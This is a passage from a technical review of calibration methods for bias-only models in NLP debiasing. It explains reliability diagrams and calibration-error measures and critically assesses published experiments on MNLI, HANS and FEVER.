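Whether calibrating a bias-only model should raise or lower ID accuracy depends on the direction of the model's calibration error. A single example can't show that direction, because a sentence pair in MNLI comes with a label but no true probability to compare with the model's output. A reliability diagram groups examples to which the model gave about the same probability for a label, and shows how often that label occurred in each group, across the whole range of probabilities. The method comes from meteorology (Kull, Kängsepp et al., 2019, *Beyond temperature scaling*).

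### Drawing the diagram

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual recipe:

1. Run the model on a set of labelled examples. For each one, record the predicted label, the probability the model gives to it (its confidence), and whether the prediction is right.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, say ten bins of width 0.1, and put each example into the bin that contains its confidence.
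3. For each bin B, compute the mean confidence, conf(B), and the share of correct predictions, acc(B).
4. Plot acc(B) against conf(B). A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

Suppose the top bin holds 1,000 cases with a mean confidence of 0.95, and the model is right on 800 of them. Its accuracy is 0.80, so the bar ends 0.15 below the diagonal and the model is over-confident in this range. Chance cannot explain a gap this large. If the true rate were 0.95, the number of correct answers would typically be within about 7 of 950. If the bin held only ten cases and the model got eight right, the gap would be the same, but a calibrated model would do that badly or worse about 9% of the time.

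The diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a tall gap may concern almost nobody. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of the n examples:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

If the 1,000 cases above are a tenth of the dataset, their bin adds 0.015 to the ECE. The absolute value removes the sign, so an ECE of 0.10 could belong to an over-confident or an under-confident model, and only the diagram shows which.

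### The predicted label or every label

Kull and colleagues call this plot a confidence-reliability diagram, because it checks only the probability of the predicted label. Debiasing also uses the probabilities of the other labels, since the correct label is often not the one the bias-only model predicts.

A classwise-reliability diagram covers one label at a time. For "entailment", each example goes into a bin according to the probability the model gives to entailment, whether or not that is its top choice. The height of the bar is the share of examples in the bin that really are entailments. Repeating this for every label and averaging the weighted gaps gives Kull and colleagues' classwise-ECE:

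classwise-ECE = (1/k) Σⱼ Σₘ (|Bₘⱼ| / n) · |freqⱼ(Bₘⱼ) − probⱼ(Bₘⱼ)|

Here k is the number of labels, Bₘⱼ is the m-th bin for label j, probⱼ is the mean probability the model gives to label j in that bin, and freqⱼ is how often label j occurs there.

Over-confidence looks different in the two plots. In the confidence diagram, the bars fall below the diagonal. In the classwise diagram, the high bins fall below it and the low bins rise above it, because the probabilities sum to 1 and too much on one label leaves too little for the others. Suppose the model gave those 1,000 cases 0.95 for entailment and 0.025 for each of the other two labels, and that 800 are entailments, 100 neutral and 100 contradictions. The high bin for entailment is then 0.15 below the diagonal, and the low bins for neutral and contradiction are each 0.075 above it. On these cases alone, ECE is 0.15 but classwise-ECE is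 (0.15 + 0.075 + 0.075)/3, or 0.10. A classwise-ECE from one study is therefore not comparable with an ordinary ECE from another.

The classwise diagram also shows a preference for one label, which the confidence diagram can miss. Suppose a model predicts "entailment" and "contradiction" equally often, always with probability 0.6, and is right 70% of the time when it predicts "entailment" and 50% of the time when it predicts "contradiction". It is right 60% of the time overall, so its confidence diagram shows perfect calibration, even though 0.6 is 0.1 too low for "entailment" and 0.1 too high for "contradiction".

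Kull and colleagues tested the calibration of a ten-class image classifier after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant. They drew 10,000 sets of artificial labels from the classifier's own probabilities and computed the ECE for each set. If the classifier were calibrated, its ECE on the real labels should be typical of these values. The artificial ECE was higher than the real one in 170 of the sets (p = 0.017), so the test did not reject calibration of the predicted label at the 1% level. The same test on classwise-ECE rejected calibration (p < 0.0001).

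### Four bias-only models from 2021

Xiong and colleagues drew classwise diagrams for the word-overlap model on MNLI and the claim-only model on FEVER, and confidence diagrams for all three of their MNLI models. The table gives accuracy and classwise-ECE in percent, both measured on the training sets before calibration. The last column follows from the threshold rule.

| Bias-only model | Dataset | Accuracy | Classwise-ECE | Diagnosis | Predicted ID accuracy of the main model after calibration |
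|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap features | MNLI | 54.8 | 9.83 | over-confident | higher |
| Shallow BERT | MNLI | 63.2 | 7.41 | over-confident | higher |
| Hypothesis-only | MNLI | 63.8 | 3.01 | under-confident | lower |
| Claim-only | FEVER | 60.6 | 7.11 | none given | no prediction |

The opposite predictions in the last column help test whether calibration just improves training in some general way. If it did, ID accuracy should rise with all three models on MNLI. Xiong and colleagues leave FEVER out of this test because its development and training sets have different mixes of labels.

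The shallow model is probably over-confident because training kept raising its confidence after it had learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly. Guo and colleagues observed that a network at this point can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. The shallow BERT is very large for its 2,000 training examples, so it can fit them closely and still be wrong on more than a third of MNLI.

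The classwise-ECE of Xiong and colleagues' shallow model also limits how extreme its probabilities can have been. At 63.2% accuracy, a model that met Utama and colleagues' criterion (more than 90% of predictions above 0.9) would overstate the probability of its predicted labels by an average of at least 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.632 = 0.178 per example. It would understate the remaining labels by the same total, so its classwise-ECE, averaged over the three labels, would be at least 2 × 0.178 / 3, or 11.9%. The measured value is 7.41%, so the shallow model was over-confident but did not meet the criterion, even though it followed the same training recipe. Over-confidence is therefore a weaker explanation for its large ID losses than one would expect from the recipe alone.

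The overlap model may also overrate entailment. Xiong and colleagues trained it on two labels, merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", which covers about two thirds of MNLI, so always predicting "non-entailment" would be about 67% accurate. If the 54.8% in the table refers to these two labels, the model was wrong in more than half of the cases where it predicted "entailment". A model that overrates entailment everywhere is over-confident about pairs with high overlap but under-confident about pairs with low overlap, where it should assign a higher probability to "non-entailment". Calling such a model over-confident describes only part of the error, and dividing its logits by a constant cannot correct the rest. The published diagrams do not show whether the model has this problem, because the confidence diagram covers only predicted labels and the classwise diagram averages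 the labels within each bin.

### Good calibration without good debiasing

The useless model that always answers 0.5 has an ECE of zero, and Kull and colleagues point out that any model that predicts the overall label frequencies for every input is almost perfectly calibrated. The overlap model has the largest calibration error in the table, yet it still made the main model more accurate on HANS. Classwise-ECE is therefore a poor guide for choosing between different kinds of bias-only model, and is better suited to comparing the same model before and after calibration.

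Kull and colleagues recommend also reporting a score such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It penalises uninformative probabilities as well as badly calibrated ones, so ECE and the Brier score can rank models differently. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) worked with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and altered internal components that inflated its stated confidence in its answers. One alteration gave an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161 on a set of factual questions. Another gave a worse ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146.

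The Brier score also has a weakness for debiasing. In the previous section's worked example, overlap made entailment 80% likely. Predicting 0.8 for those inputs gives a Brier score of 0.16, predicting 0.95 gives 0.1825, and predicting 0.5 gives 0.25, so the over-confident 0.95 scores better than the uninformative 0.5. Yet the debiased model was no more accurate OOD with 0.95 than with 0.5, and it was far less accurate ID. A more informative bias-only model can still do more damage because the size of its correction affects the main model's training.

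### Groups that share a score

Suppose a bias-only model gives 0.75 to two equally large groups of inputs, and entailment is 90% likely in one and 60% likely in the other. Together they contain 75% entailments, so the bar sits exactly on the diagonal. But the main model's threshold is 0.75 for both groups, when it should be 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The correction is too weak for the first group and too strong for the second. (This is the spread of true values within a score group that Theorem 1 allows for.)

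Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call this kind of error "grouping loss" in *Beyond calibration*. They use a known decomposition of the expected Brier score into three parts: calibration loss, grouping loss, and the loss that remains even with the true probabilities. In the example, the calibration loss is 0. The grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225, since each group's true rate is 0.15 away from the score. The remaining loss is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.4, which is 0.165. The total is 0.1875, which matches the expected Brier score for a constant score of 0.75 when 75% of the inputs are entailments.

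One method for estimating grouping loss splits the inputs that share a score into regions and compares the observed frequencies between regions. It misses differences within a region, so it gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. Researchers using it found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, especially on data that differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same idea to the confidence scores of large language models.

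The method of Perez-Lebel and colleagues compares scores with the probability of the label given the whole input, but a bias-only model's scores should be compared with the probability given the shortcut alone. Two pairs with the same overlap but different meanings should get the same score, and a method that splits them by meaning would count the model's lack of information about meaning as an error. The regions should therefore depend only on the shortcut. For the overlap model, one could draw one diagram for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise and another for the rest. If both curves lie on the diagonal, combining these two groups at least hides no error.

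### Diagrams drawn on the training data

A model can look calibrated on its training examples and be over-confident on new ones. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) tracked an image classifier as it trained on 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks. Early on, its ECE was below 0.05 on both the training and the test images, although it got more than 20% of the test images wrong. Later, its ECE on the training images fell to zero; on the test images it rose close to the error rate, because the model gave nearly all its predictions a confidence near 1. In their experiments with several network types, the gap between test and training ECE never exceeded the gap between test and training error. They present this as an empirical regularity with exceptions.

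If a bias-only model has memorised individual sentences, its outputs may match the training labels but still not be the probabilities that debiasing requires. Xiong and colleagues measured classwise-ECE on the training sets, so how far their results hold for new data depends on how much each model could memorise.

The shallow BERT was trained on only about 0.5% of MNLI's training pairs, so its figure is almost a held-out measurement. The overlap model uses a handful of numerical features and can memorise little. The risk of over-fitting is greater for the hypothesis-only model, which takes full sentences as input. It reached 63.8% accuracy on the training set, while the hypothesis-only BERT of He and colleagues reached 52.5% on MNLI. The two models differ, so the comparison is loose, but some of the 63.8% may well come from over-fitting. If the model's mean confidence were 60% and its accuracy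 on new pairs 55%, it would be under-confident on the training data but over-confident on new pairs. Its diagnosis is therefore the least secure of the three, and it is also the only one that predicts a fall in ID accuracy.

The overlap and claim-only models have calibration errors of 9.83% and 7.11% on the training set. Over-fitting cannot explain these errors, since it lowers calibration error on training data. Carrell and colleagues typically found training ECEs near zero in networks trained with cross-entropy. The overlap model's error may instead come from its apparent preference for "entailment".

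To reduce the risk of over-fitting, one can split the training set into parts and train the bias-only model once for each part, leaving that part out. Each model then predicts probabilities for the part it was not trained on. A reliability diagram drawn from these probabilities is a fair check of calibration, and the same probabilities can be used for debiasing.

### The choice of bins

Errors within a wide bin can cancel. If 500 cases have a confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.72, and another 500 have a confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.68, a single bin containing them all averages 0.70 on both measures and shows no gap, although each group has a gap of 0.10. Narrower bins reveal such errors but contain fewer cases, so their observed frequencies are noisier. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, that noise adds apparent miscalibration. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple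 Unreliable Labels* (2026) names both problems as errors that any estimate of ECE must account for. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to give every bin the same number of cases instead of the same width.

The effect of the number of bins on ECE depends on the data. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the model's stated confidences were 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin's boundary moved many answers. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) varied the number of bins from 20 to 50 in image tasks and found only small changes for most methods, with no change in their ranking. If Xiong and colleagues' values were uncertain by a similar 13%, the overlap model's 9.83% would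 move by about 1.3 points and remain far above the hypothesis-only model's 3.01%, but the difference between 7.41% and 7.11% would be smaller than the uncertainty.

More data and better bins cannot remove the problem entirely. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of squared calibration error can be guaranteed accurate on a finite sample without assumptions about the model or the data. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a second classifier, which learns to predict the label from the first model's probabilities. For the absolute error used in ECE, this classifier only has to identify whether each probability is too high or too low, without finding the exact frequencies. This suits bias-only models, where the direction of the error determines how calibration should affect ID accuracy.

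Even an exact ECE would understate the effect of errors near 0 and 1 on debiasing, because ECE measures differences between probabilities, while debiasing divides by them. Suppose the bias-only model gives a label a probability of 0.01 when its true rate is 0.05. The gap is 0.04, and inverse reweighting gives each example with that label a weight of 100 instead of 20. If the model gives 0.51 when the true rate is 0.55, the gap is again 0.04, but the weight is 1.96 instead of 1.82. With ten equal-width bins, probabilities of 0.001 and 0.09 also fall in the same bin, although their weights are 1,000 and 11. For debiasing, the lowest bins of the classwise diagram should be the narrowest and be examined most closely.

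### Sentence pairs with more than one valid label

Reliability diagrams count each prediction as right or wrong, but people often disagree about whether one sentence entails another. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, compared this disagreement with the uncertainty of classifiers trained on MNLI, using pairs that many annotators had labelled. The rank correlation between the models' average uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was about −0.01 for 24 small BERT models and 0.13 for a group of classifiers built on language models with around a billion parameters. A classifier's probabilities are therefore a poor indicator of how much people disagree about a pair. Mickus and colleagues also note that ECE assumes each example has one valid label.

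The way a dataset records its labels can change the diagram. Suppose 70% of readers would choose "entailment" for each pair in some group. The calibrated probability is 0.7 if the dataset records one reader's choice per pair, but 1 if it records the majority's choice, because every label is then "entailment". The right standard for a bias-only model is the labels recorded in the training data, because the main model learns from them. A diagram drawn on held-out pairs is a fair check only if their labels were recorded the same way.

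## Experiments that calibrate the bias-only model on language tasks

Xiong and colleagues tested whether miscalibration reduces accuracy by adding a calibration step to the usual procedure. They trained a bias-only model, calibrated its probabilities, and then used the calibrated probabilities to debias the main model. They call this MoCaD, for "modeling, calibrating and debiasing". It works with any method that trains the bias-only model separately, because it changes only the probabilities.

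### Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration

Temperature scaling divides the bias-only model's logits z by a single number, the temperature T, before converting them into probabilities:

calibrated p = softmax(z / T).

The softmax function exponentiates each score and rescales the results to sum to 1. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, while a T below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. The fitted T minimises cross-entropy. With two labels, dividing the logits by T divides the log-odds by T, so a probability of 0.95 (odds of 19) becomes 0.8 (odds of 4) when T is about 2.1. In the worked example from the theory section, this change raises the debiased model's accuracy from 55% to 80% ID and from 70% to 80% OOD.

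Changing the temperature T doesn't change the order of the label probabilities, so each input's predicted label stays the same. It also cannot correct the bias-only model's preference for one label, because with two labels a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is.

Dirichlet calibration, from Kull and colleagues, recombines the log-probabilities of all the labels:

calibrated p = softmax(W ln p + b).

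Here W is a square matrix with one row and one column per label, and b is a list of constants, one per label (not the probability b of the earlier sections). With three labels there are 12 parameters, where temperature scaling has one. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W has 1/T along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is zero. More parameters make over-fitting easier, so the training loss penalises the off-diagonal entries of W and the constants, but Xiong and colleagues dropped the constants. They chose the strength of the penalty by ID accuracy on the development sets, and averaged the calibrators from a five-fold cross-validation.

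Even without the constants, this calibrator can change the predicted label. Suppose W has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A pair with probabilities of 0.6 for entailment and 0.4 for non-entailment then gets scores in the ratio 0.36 to 0.4. The calibrated probability of entailment is therefore 0.47, and the prediction switches to non-entailment.

The next table gives classwise-ECE and accuracy for the four bias-only models, in percent, on their training sets.

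| Bias-only model | ECE, uncalibrated | ECE, temperature | ECE, Dirichlet | Accuracy, uncalibrated or temperature | Accuracy, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap features | 9.83 | 7.70 | 4.47 | 54.8 | 69.9 |
| Shallow BERT | 7.41 | 3.07 | 1.45 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| Hypothesis-only | 3.01 | 2.38 | 0.87 | 63.8 | 64.0 |
| Claim-only | 7.11 | 6.23 | 1.73 | 60.6 | 62.7 |

Temperature scaling removed 59% of the shallow BERT's calibration error, but only 22% of the overlap model's and 12% of the claim-only model's. It corrects only uniform over- or under-confidence, so most of the error in the overlap and claim-only models must be of another kind, such as a preference for one label.

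The overlap model's jump in accuracy supports the same conclusion. This model gives "neutral" and "contradiction" equal probabilities, so it could be right on at most two thirds of MNLI if accuracy were measured over three labels. The 69.9% accuracy must therefore be measured over two labels. On that measure, the uncalibrated overlap model did 12 points worse than always answering "non-entailment", because it predicted entailment too often. The Dirichlet-calibrated model did 3 points better than always answering "non-entailment".

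This gain complicates the experiment, since a main model might improve because its bias-only model became more accurate rather than less confident. The calibrator receives only the bias-only model's output probabilities, so it cannot learn anything new about word overlap, but it can remove the preference for entailment, which is itself a calibration error. The Dirichlet results with the overlap model are therefore evidence that calibration in the broad sense matters, but poor evidence about over-confidence. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test of over-confidence because it changes only confidence. With the shallow and hypothesis-only models, the two calibrators are almost equally clean tests, because Dirichlet calibration raised their accuracy by only 0.2 points.

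### Results with product of experts

In every experiment, Xiong and colleagues used BERT-base as the main model. They combined it with four debiasing methods (product of experts, DRiFt, inverse reweighting and Learned-Mixin), tested each method without calibration, with temperature scaling and with Dirichlet calibration, and ran every combination five times. These are the accuracies for product of experts, in percent, with standard deviations over the five runs.

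| Bias-only model | Test set | Ordinary training | Uncalibrated | Temperature | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap features | MNLI (ID) | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 82.8 ± 0.4 | 83.9 ± 0.3 | 84.1 ± 0.3 |
| | HANS (OOD) | 61.2 ± 3.2 | 68.1 ± 3.4 | 69.1 ± 2.8 | 70.7 ± 1.5 |
| Shallow BERT | MNLI (ID) | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 80.7 ± 0.2 | 82.1 ± 0.2 | 82.3 ± 0.3 |
| | HANS (OOD) | 61.2 ± 3.2 | 69.0 ± 2.4 | 69.9 ± 1.6 | 70.7 ± 1.0 |
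| Hypothesis-only | MNLI (ID) | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 82.9 ± 0.3 | 82.7 ± 0.4 |
| | Hard-CD (OOD) | 76.8 ± 0.4 | 79.4 ± 0.4 | 79.6 ± 0.4 | 79.4 ± 0.2 |
| | Hard-SP (OOD) | 72.6 ± 2.0 | 76.8 ± 2.4 | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 77.6 ± 2.1 |
| Claim-only | FEVER (ID) | 87.1 ± 0.6 | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 82.0 ± 0.9 | 87.1 ± 1.0 |
| | Fever-Symmetric v1 (OOD) | 56.5 ± 0.9 | 62.0 ± 1.3 | 63.3 ± 0.9 | 65.9 ± 1.1 |
| | Fever-Symmetric v2 (OOD) | 63.9 ± 0.9 | 65.9 ± 0.6 | 66.4 ± 0.8 | 69.1 ± 0.8 |

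On MNLI, the accuracies of DRiFt and inverse reweighting changed in the same directions. The next table gives the changes from the uncalibrated version, in percentage points. The OOD test is HANS for the overlap and shallow models and Hard-SP for the hypothesis-only model.

| Bias-only model | Method | ID, temperature | ID, Dirichlet | OOD, temperature | OOD, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
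| Overlap features | DRiFt | +1.2 | +1.8 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| | Inverse reweighting | +1.1 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Shallow BERT | DRiFt | +1.3 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| | Inverse reweighting | +2.7 | +2.8 | +1.1 | +3.5 |
| Hypothesis-only | DRiFt | −0.4 | −0.7 | +1.1 | +2.7 |
| | Inverse reweighting | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.8 | +3.7 |

### The two over-confident models

With the overlap model, debiasing by product of experts lowered ID accuracy by 1.4 points. Temperature scaling recovered 1.1 of those points, and Dirichlet calibration recovered 1.3. The standard deviations are 0.4 or less, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Temperature scaling left most of the overlap model's calibration error in place. That fits Theorem 2, which ties ID accuracy to how far the bias-only probabilities spread from even odds, not to calibration itself.

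The shallow BERT gave the largest ID losses on MNLI, and the first section left open whether over-confidence or lost training data caused them. Product of experts lost 3.5 points with this model, of which temperature scaling recovered 1.4 and Dirichlet calibration 1.6. DRiFt and inverse reweighting still lost between 2.3 and 2.8 points after calibration. Dirichlet calibration had reduced the shallow model's classwise-ECE to 1.45%, so little miscalibration remained to explain these losses. Over-confidence thus accounts for at most about half of the loss with this model. Its share may be smaller, because lowering confidence also returns weight to the examples the shortcut solves and so restores some of the lost training data.

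Calibrating the bias-only model raised HANS accuracy in all twelve comparisons (two bias-only models, three methods, two calibrators), as the threshold rule predicts when that model is over-confident. If the model's confidence only set the strength of debiasing, lowering it would have raised ID accuracy but lowered HANS accuracy towards the 61.2% of ordinary training.

The individual rises are weak evidence, though. Eleven of the twelve are smaller than the standard deviation of the uncalibrated score, and averaging over five runs does not reduce the noise enough to make up for this. The best-looking result for product of experts, a 2.6-point rise from 68.1% to 70.7%, has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Only the 3.5-point rise for inverse reweighting with the shallow BERT exceeds twice its standard error.

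The consistency of these differences is stronger evidence than their size. If calibration had no effect, the uncalibrated version would have the lowest of the three mean scores a third of the time. With the overlap model, it had the lowest score for all three methods, which would happen by chance about once in 27 times.

The same calculation is less trustworthy for the shallow BERT, because the calibrated and uncalibrated models were selected differently. HANS has no separate development set, so Xiong and colleagues followed earlier work and selected models on the test set. For the calibrated runs, they took the model from the second-to-last epoch because they had noticed that these runs converged faster on HANS. Part of the difference could therefore come from the choice of epoch. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022), which tests a different loss function on MNLI and HANS,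 also follows earlier work in selecting models on HANS, and warns that its main setting was tuned on the test set.

*Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* also collects published results, including two for uncalibrated product of experts with a known shortcut. One implementation scores 82.9% on MNLI and 67.9% on HANS, close to the uncalibrated scores above. The other scores 84.2% and 66.3%. The ID difference between them is 1.3 points, as large as the gain from calibrating the overlap model. Comparing calibrated and uncalibrated results within one study, where the rest of the set-up is the same, is therefore much safer than comparing them across studies.

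Reporting HANS accuracy separately for each label would have tested the mechanism more directly. Every HANS pair has high overlap, and an over-confident bias-only model should make the main model label true entailments as non-entailment. Calibration should therefore help mainly on the half where the answer is "entailment". If the gains came from the other half, they would need an explanation other than the threshold. The published tables give a single HANS score for each method, so they don't show which half improved.

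### The hypothesis-only model, where accuracy in distribution falls

Calibration might improve training in general, which would also explain most of the results so far. The hypothesis-only model is the best test of this explanation because it was under-confident on the training data, so the theory predicts that calibrating it will lower ID accuracy.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy did fall with both calibrators and all three methods the theory covers. Product of experts went from 83.2% to 82.9% with temperature scaling and to 82.7% with Dirichlet calibration. The falls are small, between 0.3 and 0.7 points, but ID accuracy varies little between runs. Each of the three falls is at least 2.5 times its standard error with Dirichlet calibration and around twice its standard error with temperature scaling. A general benefit of calibration cannot explain these falls, and neither can the accuracy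 of the bias-only model, which hardly changed.

All six drops come from a single hypothesis-only model, because Xiong and colleagues used the same one for every method. The standard deviations therefore reflect variation in training the main model, but not how much the results would change if the hypothesis-only model were retrained. This is weak support for a prediction about the sign of a half-point effect.

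The fall in ID accuracy also does not confirm that the hypothesis-only model was originally under-confident. Making any bias-only model's predictions more extreme should lower ID accuracy, even if the model was already over-confident on new sentences, which over-fitting could have caused here. OOD accuracy would normally distinguish the two cases, because it should rise if the change corrected under-confidence and fall if it added to over-confidence.

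Hard-CD and Hard-SP are poor test sets for this purpose because an overly strong correction can score higher on them than the right one. Hard-SP accuracy rose with every method, by up to 3.7 points for inverse reweighting, but it might have risen even if calibration had pushed the probabilities too far. Hard-CD accuracy barely changed (79.4%, 79.6% and 79.4% for product of experts). Xiong and colleagues suggest this is because the set's contents depend on one particular biased classifier. A test set in which each hypothesis appears equally often with each label, as each claim does in Fever-Symmetric, would have been a clearer test.

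This case also does not distinguish between the two explanations for the drop in in-distribution accuracy, because sharper bias-only probabilities also down-weight more training examples.

### FEVER

Calibrating the claim-only model produced the clearest OOD gains. Dirichlet calibration raised the accuracy of product of experts from 62.0% to 65.9% on the first version of Fever-Symmetric and from 65.9% to 69.1% on the second. DRiFt gained 3.4 and 3.1 points, and inverse reweighting gained 3.0 points on each version. Fever-Symmetric is balanced, so over-correction cannot inflate these scores as it can on the hard subsets of MNLI.

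With temperature scaling, these methods gained between 0.2 and 1.3 points. The theory predicts a small gain here, since temperature scaling barely reduced the claim-only model's calibration error. But this also means that the large gains come from the part of the correction that does more than adjust confidence. Dirichlet calibration raised the claim-only model's accuracy by 2.1 points, so it changed some predicted labels as well as their probabilities.

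The test sets are small. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (2023), which uses the same benchmark for another debiasing method, reports 717 and 712 pairs in the two versions. A gain of 3.9 points on the first is about 28 pairs. All five runs use the same test pairs, so the standard deviations do not show how much the score would change with a different sample of claims. For a single accuracy of 66%, that sampling error is about 1.8 points, though it partly cancels when two models are compared on the same pairs.

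The theory does not explain the changes in ID accuracy on FEVER. Temperature scaling lowered it from 84.0% to 82.0%, while Dirichlet calibration raised it to 87.1%, level with ordinary training. With DRiFt it reached 87.4%, slightly above ordinary training. A debiased model should not beat a well-trained ordinary one on data like the training data. Xiong and colleagues attribute the result to the development set, whose mix of labels differs from that of the training set. A calibrator with separate weights for each label can shift the main model towards or away from a label, which helps if the shift matches the development set's mix.

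Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) later found a much larger anomaly of the same kind in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*. They trained product of experts with a bias-only model that saw only the evidence, and accuracy on the FEVER development set rose from 86.1% to as much as 93.4%. Debiasing should not add seven points to accuracy on data from the training distribution, so this set seems a poor measure of ID accuracy. It was reasonable for Xiong and colleagues to leave FEVER out of their test of Theorem 2, although this also removed a result unfavorable to temperature scaling.

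### Changing the temperature by hand

Because a fitted calibrator gives only one point of comparison, Xiong and colleagues also set T by hand to values from 0.7 to 1.5, in steps of 0.1, and trained the main model with product of experts at each value. They did this for both the overlap model and the hypothesis-only model. With two labels, a bias-only probability of 0.8 becomes 0.88 at T = 0.7 and 0.72 at T = 1.5.

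With both bias-only models, ID accuracy rose as the temperature rose and confidence fell, within a range of roughly 81% to 84%. Changing the temperature leaves the bias-only model's predicted labels unchanged, so its accuracy does not explain the trend. Because ID accuracy responds to temperature in the same way with both models, the difference in their ID results after calibration comes from calibration moving their confidence in opposite directions.

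However, the temperature sweep is a weak test of the theory. At very high temperatures, the bias-only model gives every label nearly the same probability, so the correction vanishes and the main model returns to ordinary training and 84.2% accuracy. Almost any explanation of the drop in ID accuracy therefore predicts that accuracy will rise with temperature.

Xiong and colleagues did not publish the OOD accuracy curve for the temperature sweep, though it would have been far more informative. If the bias-only model's only error is its temperature, the threshold rule predicts that agreement with the signal peaks at the temperature that makes the probabilities correct. That peak should lie above T = 1 for the overlap model and below it for an under-confident hypothesis-only model. If confidence only controlled how strongly the method debiases, OOD accuracy would keep falling as T rose, with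 no peak near the calibrated value. On HANS, the two predictions differ even for small increases in T above 1.

### Accuracy on the challenge sets against calibration error

Xiong and colleagues calibrated the overlap and claim-only models with the Dirichlet calibrator, saved versions at different checkpoints, and used each to debias a main model by product of experts. In their plot, OOD accuracy fell as the bias-only model's classwise-ECE rose from about 2% to 7% on FEVER and from about 5% to 8% on MNLI. They write that these results "precisely prove Theorem 1".

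The plot cannot prove the theorem, and it does not separate the effect of calibration error from that of accuracy. Fitting the Dirichlet calibrator raised the overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so versions with lower calibration error probably also had higher accuracy. The plot uses the two bias-only models for which this problem is greatest. Repeating it with the shallow BERT would have largely avoided the problem, since Dirichlet calibration cut that model's calibration error by four fifths and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

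The results table allows a rough version of that check. As the shallow model's classwise-ECE fell from 7.41% to 3.07% and then 1.45%, HANS accuracy with product of experts rose from 69.0% to 69.9% and then 70.7%. With DRiFt, it rose from 69.1% to 70.0% and then fell to 69.4%. The product-of-experts results agree with the plot and the DRiFt results agree only partly, but all the differences are within the noise. These results also contradict Xiong and colleagues' statement that Dirichlet calibration beats temperature scaling everywhere except for Learned-Mixin on HANS.

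The accuracy gained per point of calibration error removed also varies between bias-only models. Removing 4.3 points of calibration error from the shallow model with temperature scaling raised accuracy on HANS by 0.9 points, while removing 0.9 points from the claim-only model raised accuracy on Fever-Symmetric by 1.3 points. Classwise-ECE is a poor guide for comparing different kinds of bias-only model, so this difference does not count against the theory.

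### Learned-Mixin

On HANS, calibration did not help Learned-Mixin, a method the theory does not cover. With the overlap model, its accuracy fell from 65.5% (± 3.7) to 63.2% with temperature scaling and 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration. With the shallow BERT, accuracy stayed between 66.2% and 66.5%.

Learned-Mixin's trainable weight may explain why temperature scaling had so little effect on it. The method multiplies the bias-only model's log-probabilities by this weight, so it can cancel a temperature of 2 by doubling the weight. All but two of its scores, ID and OOD, moved by no more than 0.3 points after temperature scaling. The exceptions were a 2.3-point fall on HANS and a 2.6-point rise on Hard-SP, where scores varied between runs by about as much. The losses on HANS are as uncertain as most of the gains for the other methods, so if those gains are discounted as noise, these losses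 should be too.

Learned-Mixin also has a penalty that stops it from ignoring the bias-only model. Xiong and colleagues set the penalty's strength to a value suggested in earlier work for uncalibrated models, and a different value might suit calibrated ones.

### Replications and later work

A limited literature search found no independent replication of these experiments and no later language study that measures how calibrating the bias-only model affects the main model. The evidence that calibration helps on language tasks therefore comes from one research group, one main model (BERT-base) and one example of each type of bias-only model. Xiong and colleagues released their code, so repeating the experiments would not be hard.

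In the closest later study, Zhao and colleagues varied the size of the bias-only model instead of its calibration. They trained each bias-only model on examples with one shortcut and combined it with BERT-base by product of experts. For word overlap, their challenge set contained non-entailment MNLI pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Ordinary training gave scores of 83.8% ID and 28.6% on this set. With a logistic regression on overlap features as the bias-only model, the scores were 83.5% and 38.9%. With BERT-tiny, the smallest pretrained model they tried, the scores were 80.0% and 45.3%.

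Zhao and colleagues remark that an over-confident bias-only model can hurt ID accuracy, but they give no calibration figures and did not try a calibrator. An over-confident BERT-tiny would fit their numbers. The shortcut points to the wrong label throughout their challenge set, so too strong a correction would raise accuracy there while lowering it on ordinary MNLI pairs. A larger model may also have picked up different features, or more of the signal, and size did not have a steady effect. With BERT-base as the bias-only model, ID accuracy was 82.7% and challenge accuracy 37.8%. (Two further MNLI tables in their appendix are unreliable for ID comparisons, because the rows for ordinary training and logistic regression repeat accuracies from one of the FEVER tables.)

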